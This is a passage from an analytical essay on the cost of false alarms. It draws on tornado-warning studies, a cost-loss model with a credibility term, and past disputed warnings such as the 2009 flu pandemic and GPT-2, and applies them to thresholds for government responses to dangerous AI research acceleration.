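The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, Trainor and colleagues asked what people had just done, and Ripberger and colleagues asked what people would do. Actual and perceived false alarm rates were also almost unrelated in Lim and colleagues' surveys, with a correlation of about 0.01. Respondents guessed that 39% of their local warnings were false, but the actual average was nearly 88%.

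The actual ratio was that high almost everywhere, so those surveys may have had too little variation to detect its effect. Cause and effect may also be reversed in the finding about perceptions, since someone who shelters at every warning has more reason to notice that no tornado came.

People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the warning is officially false, but people nearby may think it was a good one. *False alarms and close calls* argues that official statistics miscount real false alarms by ignoring this difference. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. A reasonable warning that turns out to be false may do little harm. Lim and colleagues found that people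 mostly felt relieved and grateful when no tornado came, and were no angrier than they had been during the warning.

LeClerc cites research that people are more tolerant of false alarms when they can recognise what caused them. Explaining false alarms may therefore matter as much as making warnings accurate. The National Weather Service had no standard way to tell the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why.

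The burden of the precaution should matter too, but these studies don't show how much. The clearest drop in protective action was for sheltering, which takes fairly little effort, and the evacuation study found almost no drop. But the hurricanes also gave people days to check the forecast for themselves, whereas a tornado warning leaves only minutes.

A high false alarm ratio probably makes some people less careful, but none of these studies shows that one or two false alarms destroy a warning system.

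### Credibility as a cost

Roulston and Smith added this effect to the cost-loss rule. Let *q* be the share of people who comply with a warning. If the precaution costs *C*, the possible loss is *L* and the probability of the event is *p*, the expected cost after a warning is:

*qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*

They then assumed that *q* rises with the probability at which forecasters issue warnings, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms:

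*q* = (warning threshold)<sup>λ</sup>

When λ is zero, everyone complies regardless. A larger λ means that people are less tolerant of false alarms.

Suppose a precaution costs 1% of the possible loss and λ is 0.2. The ordinary rule implies that forecasters should warn when the probability reaches 1%, but then only 40% of people comply. If forecasters wait until it reaches 30%, about 79% comply. When confident forecasts are fairly common, the higher threshold is best and cuts the expected cost by more than half.

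Adjusting the warning threshold helps much less when events are rare and audiences are very intolerant of false alarms. Such audiences respond only to near-certain warnings, and forecasters can seldom be nearly certain about a rare event. Roulston and Smith found that the adjustment then reduces the expected cost by less than 5%. The adjustment also helps little when the precaution costs half as much as the loss. Dangerous acceleration would be rare and a halt would be expensive, so under this model officials have little reason to wait for much stronger evidence before ordering a halt.

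A similar adjustment works for the response ladder. Let *c* be the extra cost of a measure, *a* the extra loss it averts if the danger is real, and *k* the future harm from the credibility that a false alarm destroys. The threshold becomes:

*p* > (*c* + *k*) / (*a* + *k*)

To estimate *k*, suppose that a false alarm makes a later, justified cap on computing power 10 percentage points less likely to go ahead, and that there is a 30% chance of needing such a cap. On the illustrative ladder, adding a cap has a net benefit of 140 when the danger is real, so *k* is 0.1 × 0.3 × 140, or 4.2. The table treats each measure as a separate public alarm.

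| Measure | Threshold without credibility cost | Threshold with credibility cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 5% | 21% |
| Outside evaluators | 10% | 21% |
| Waiting period | 16% | 19% |
| Cap on computing power | 30% | 31% |
| Halt | 68% | 69% |

Accounting for lost credibility hardly changes the thresholds for a cap or a halt, because those measures are already expensive. Even if an unnecessary halt did five times as much damage to credibility, the threshold for a halt would rise only to about 70%. But announcing a reporting rule as an emergency response would waste credibility. A government can avoid this by making reporting and evaluators permanent and routine, so that nobody mistakes them for a prediction of disaster.

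Ripberger and colleagues found that missed warnings reduce credibility too. If a missed warning did five times as much damage as a false alarm, the threshold for a waiting period would return to 16%. American forecasters have faced this trade-off. They raised their threshold for tornado warnings and, as a result, miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

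### Three disputed false alarms

Governments issue few warnings that resemble an alarm about AI acceleration. The closest cases are hard to judge because people still disagree about whether those alarms were false.

In 2002 the United States introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert system with five levels. The government never lowered the national alert to either of the two lowest levels, and several times raised it to orange, the second highest, without an attack following. Critics saw this as crying wolf.

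A US terrorism alert wasn't necessarily baseless just because no attack followed. In August 2004 officials raised the colour-coded threat level for financial buildings in New York, New Jersey and Washington, then admitted that much of the intelligence was years old. But the plans were real. Dhiren Barot, who had scouted some of the buildings, pleaded guilty in Britain in 2006 to conspiracy to murder. The public couldn't tell from a colour what the threat was, what to do or when it would end. The system that replaced the colours in 2011 provides for specific alerts with expiry dates.

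The World Health Organization declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009, and governments bought large stocks of vaccine that they often didn't use. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities of wasting money and causing unjustified fear. A later study estimated that the virus had killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year, many of them under 65.

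The declaration was correct if it meant that a new virus was spreading around the world, but arguably a false alarm if it meant that the virus was unusually deadly. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing by WHO but criticised it for lacking a consistent measure of severity. An AI alarm could cause the same confusion if it correctly detected that the pace of research had doubled, but the speed-up turned out to be harmless.

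The criticism may also have affected the people who issue warnings. Some observers thought it made WHO slower to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014.

**Earlier warnings about AI.** In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite this as a false alarm or a publicity stunt, though OpenAI had described the delay as an experiment in cautious release. People have since used better models for scams and propaganda, so OpenAI may have identified a real danger but overestimated GPT-2's ability to cause it.

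In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies carried on, and no catastrophe followed. The letter gave neither a probability nor a date by which harm should have appeared, so supporters can say the danger is still ahead while opponents say the warning failed. Amodei objected that the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but this is an objection to the timing and doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

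### How far the evidence applies to AI

The studies are mostly about households, but the main audience for an AI alarm would be officials and companies. In one respect they are more like soldiers or guards who operate a threat detector. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (2017) describes operators who start to ignore the system or turn it off after too many false alarms. Companies also have a financial reason to call an alarm false. They couldn't legally ignore a cap, but they could lobby against renewing it or put less effort into complying.

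PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) notes that people who respond to a false alarm can feel foolish and think they have lost face. An official who pushed for an unnecessary waiting period might hesitate to propose another for the same reason. But officials can examine the confidential evidence behind an alarm, so they are better placed than most householders to see that a mistaken warning was reasonable.

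*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* recommends arranging imperfect detectors in tiers. For example, officials could respond to an alarm from Epoch AI's detector by ordering an audit that catches 80% of real doublings and wrongly flags 20% of other cases. If the two tests made independent errors, the false alarm ratio would fall from 79% to 49%. Together they would catch only 72% of doublings, compared with 90% for the detector alone, so the combination suits a cap better than a reporting rule. Officials could wait until the audit was complete before announcing the first alarm.

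The comparison with tornadoes is less reliable because AI alarms would be rarer. Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties that had averaged about 13 tornado warnings over five years, whereas a well-designed alarm for a waiting period might go off falsely once in six years. By the time of the next alarm, people might have forgotten the false one, or it might be the only thing they remembered about the system. We can't determine which is more likely from the surveys or the experiments.

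A successful restriction could also look like a false alarm. People can see afterwards whether a tornado came because the warning doesn't stop it, whereas a waiting period might prevent the disaster. Suppose a government imposes 100 waiting periods, the danger is real in 25 cases, and the measure prevents disaster in 20 of those. The actual false alarm ratio is 75%, but the public sees nothing happen in 95 cases and a disaster despite the restriction in five. Evaluators could partly correct this impression by checking whether the held-back model had dangerous abilities and publishing what they found.

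Stating a probability should help, as it did in the salting experiment, but people can misread probabilities too. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy warns of a 5% chance, no wolf appears, and the villagers call him an alarmist. If his estimates were exactly right and the risks were independent, there would be a 60% chance that no wolf came after any of ten such warnings, so ten false alarms would be weak evidence against him.

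Low probabilities can also make people too relaxed. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23% and salting was worthwhile, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. LeClerc suggested comparing the odds with those on a typical night, but noted that this can make people overcautious.

Officials could instead publish both their estimate of the danger and the threshold for acting on it. For example, they might say that they see a 20% chance of dangerous acceleration, that a waiting period is worth imposing above 16%, and that they will lift it if an audit due in three months brings their estimate below 16%. They should also say that they expect four out of five warnings issued at 20% to be false alarms.
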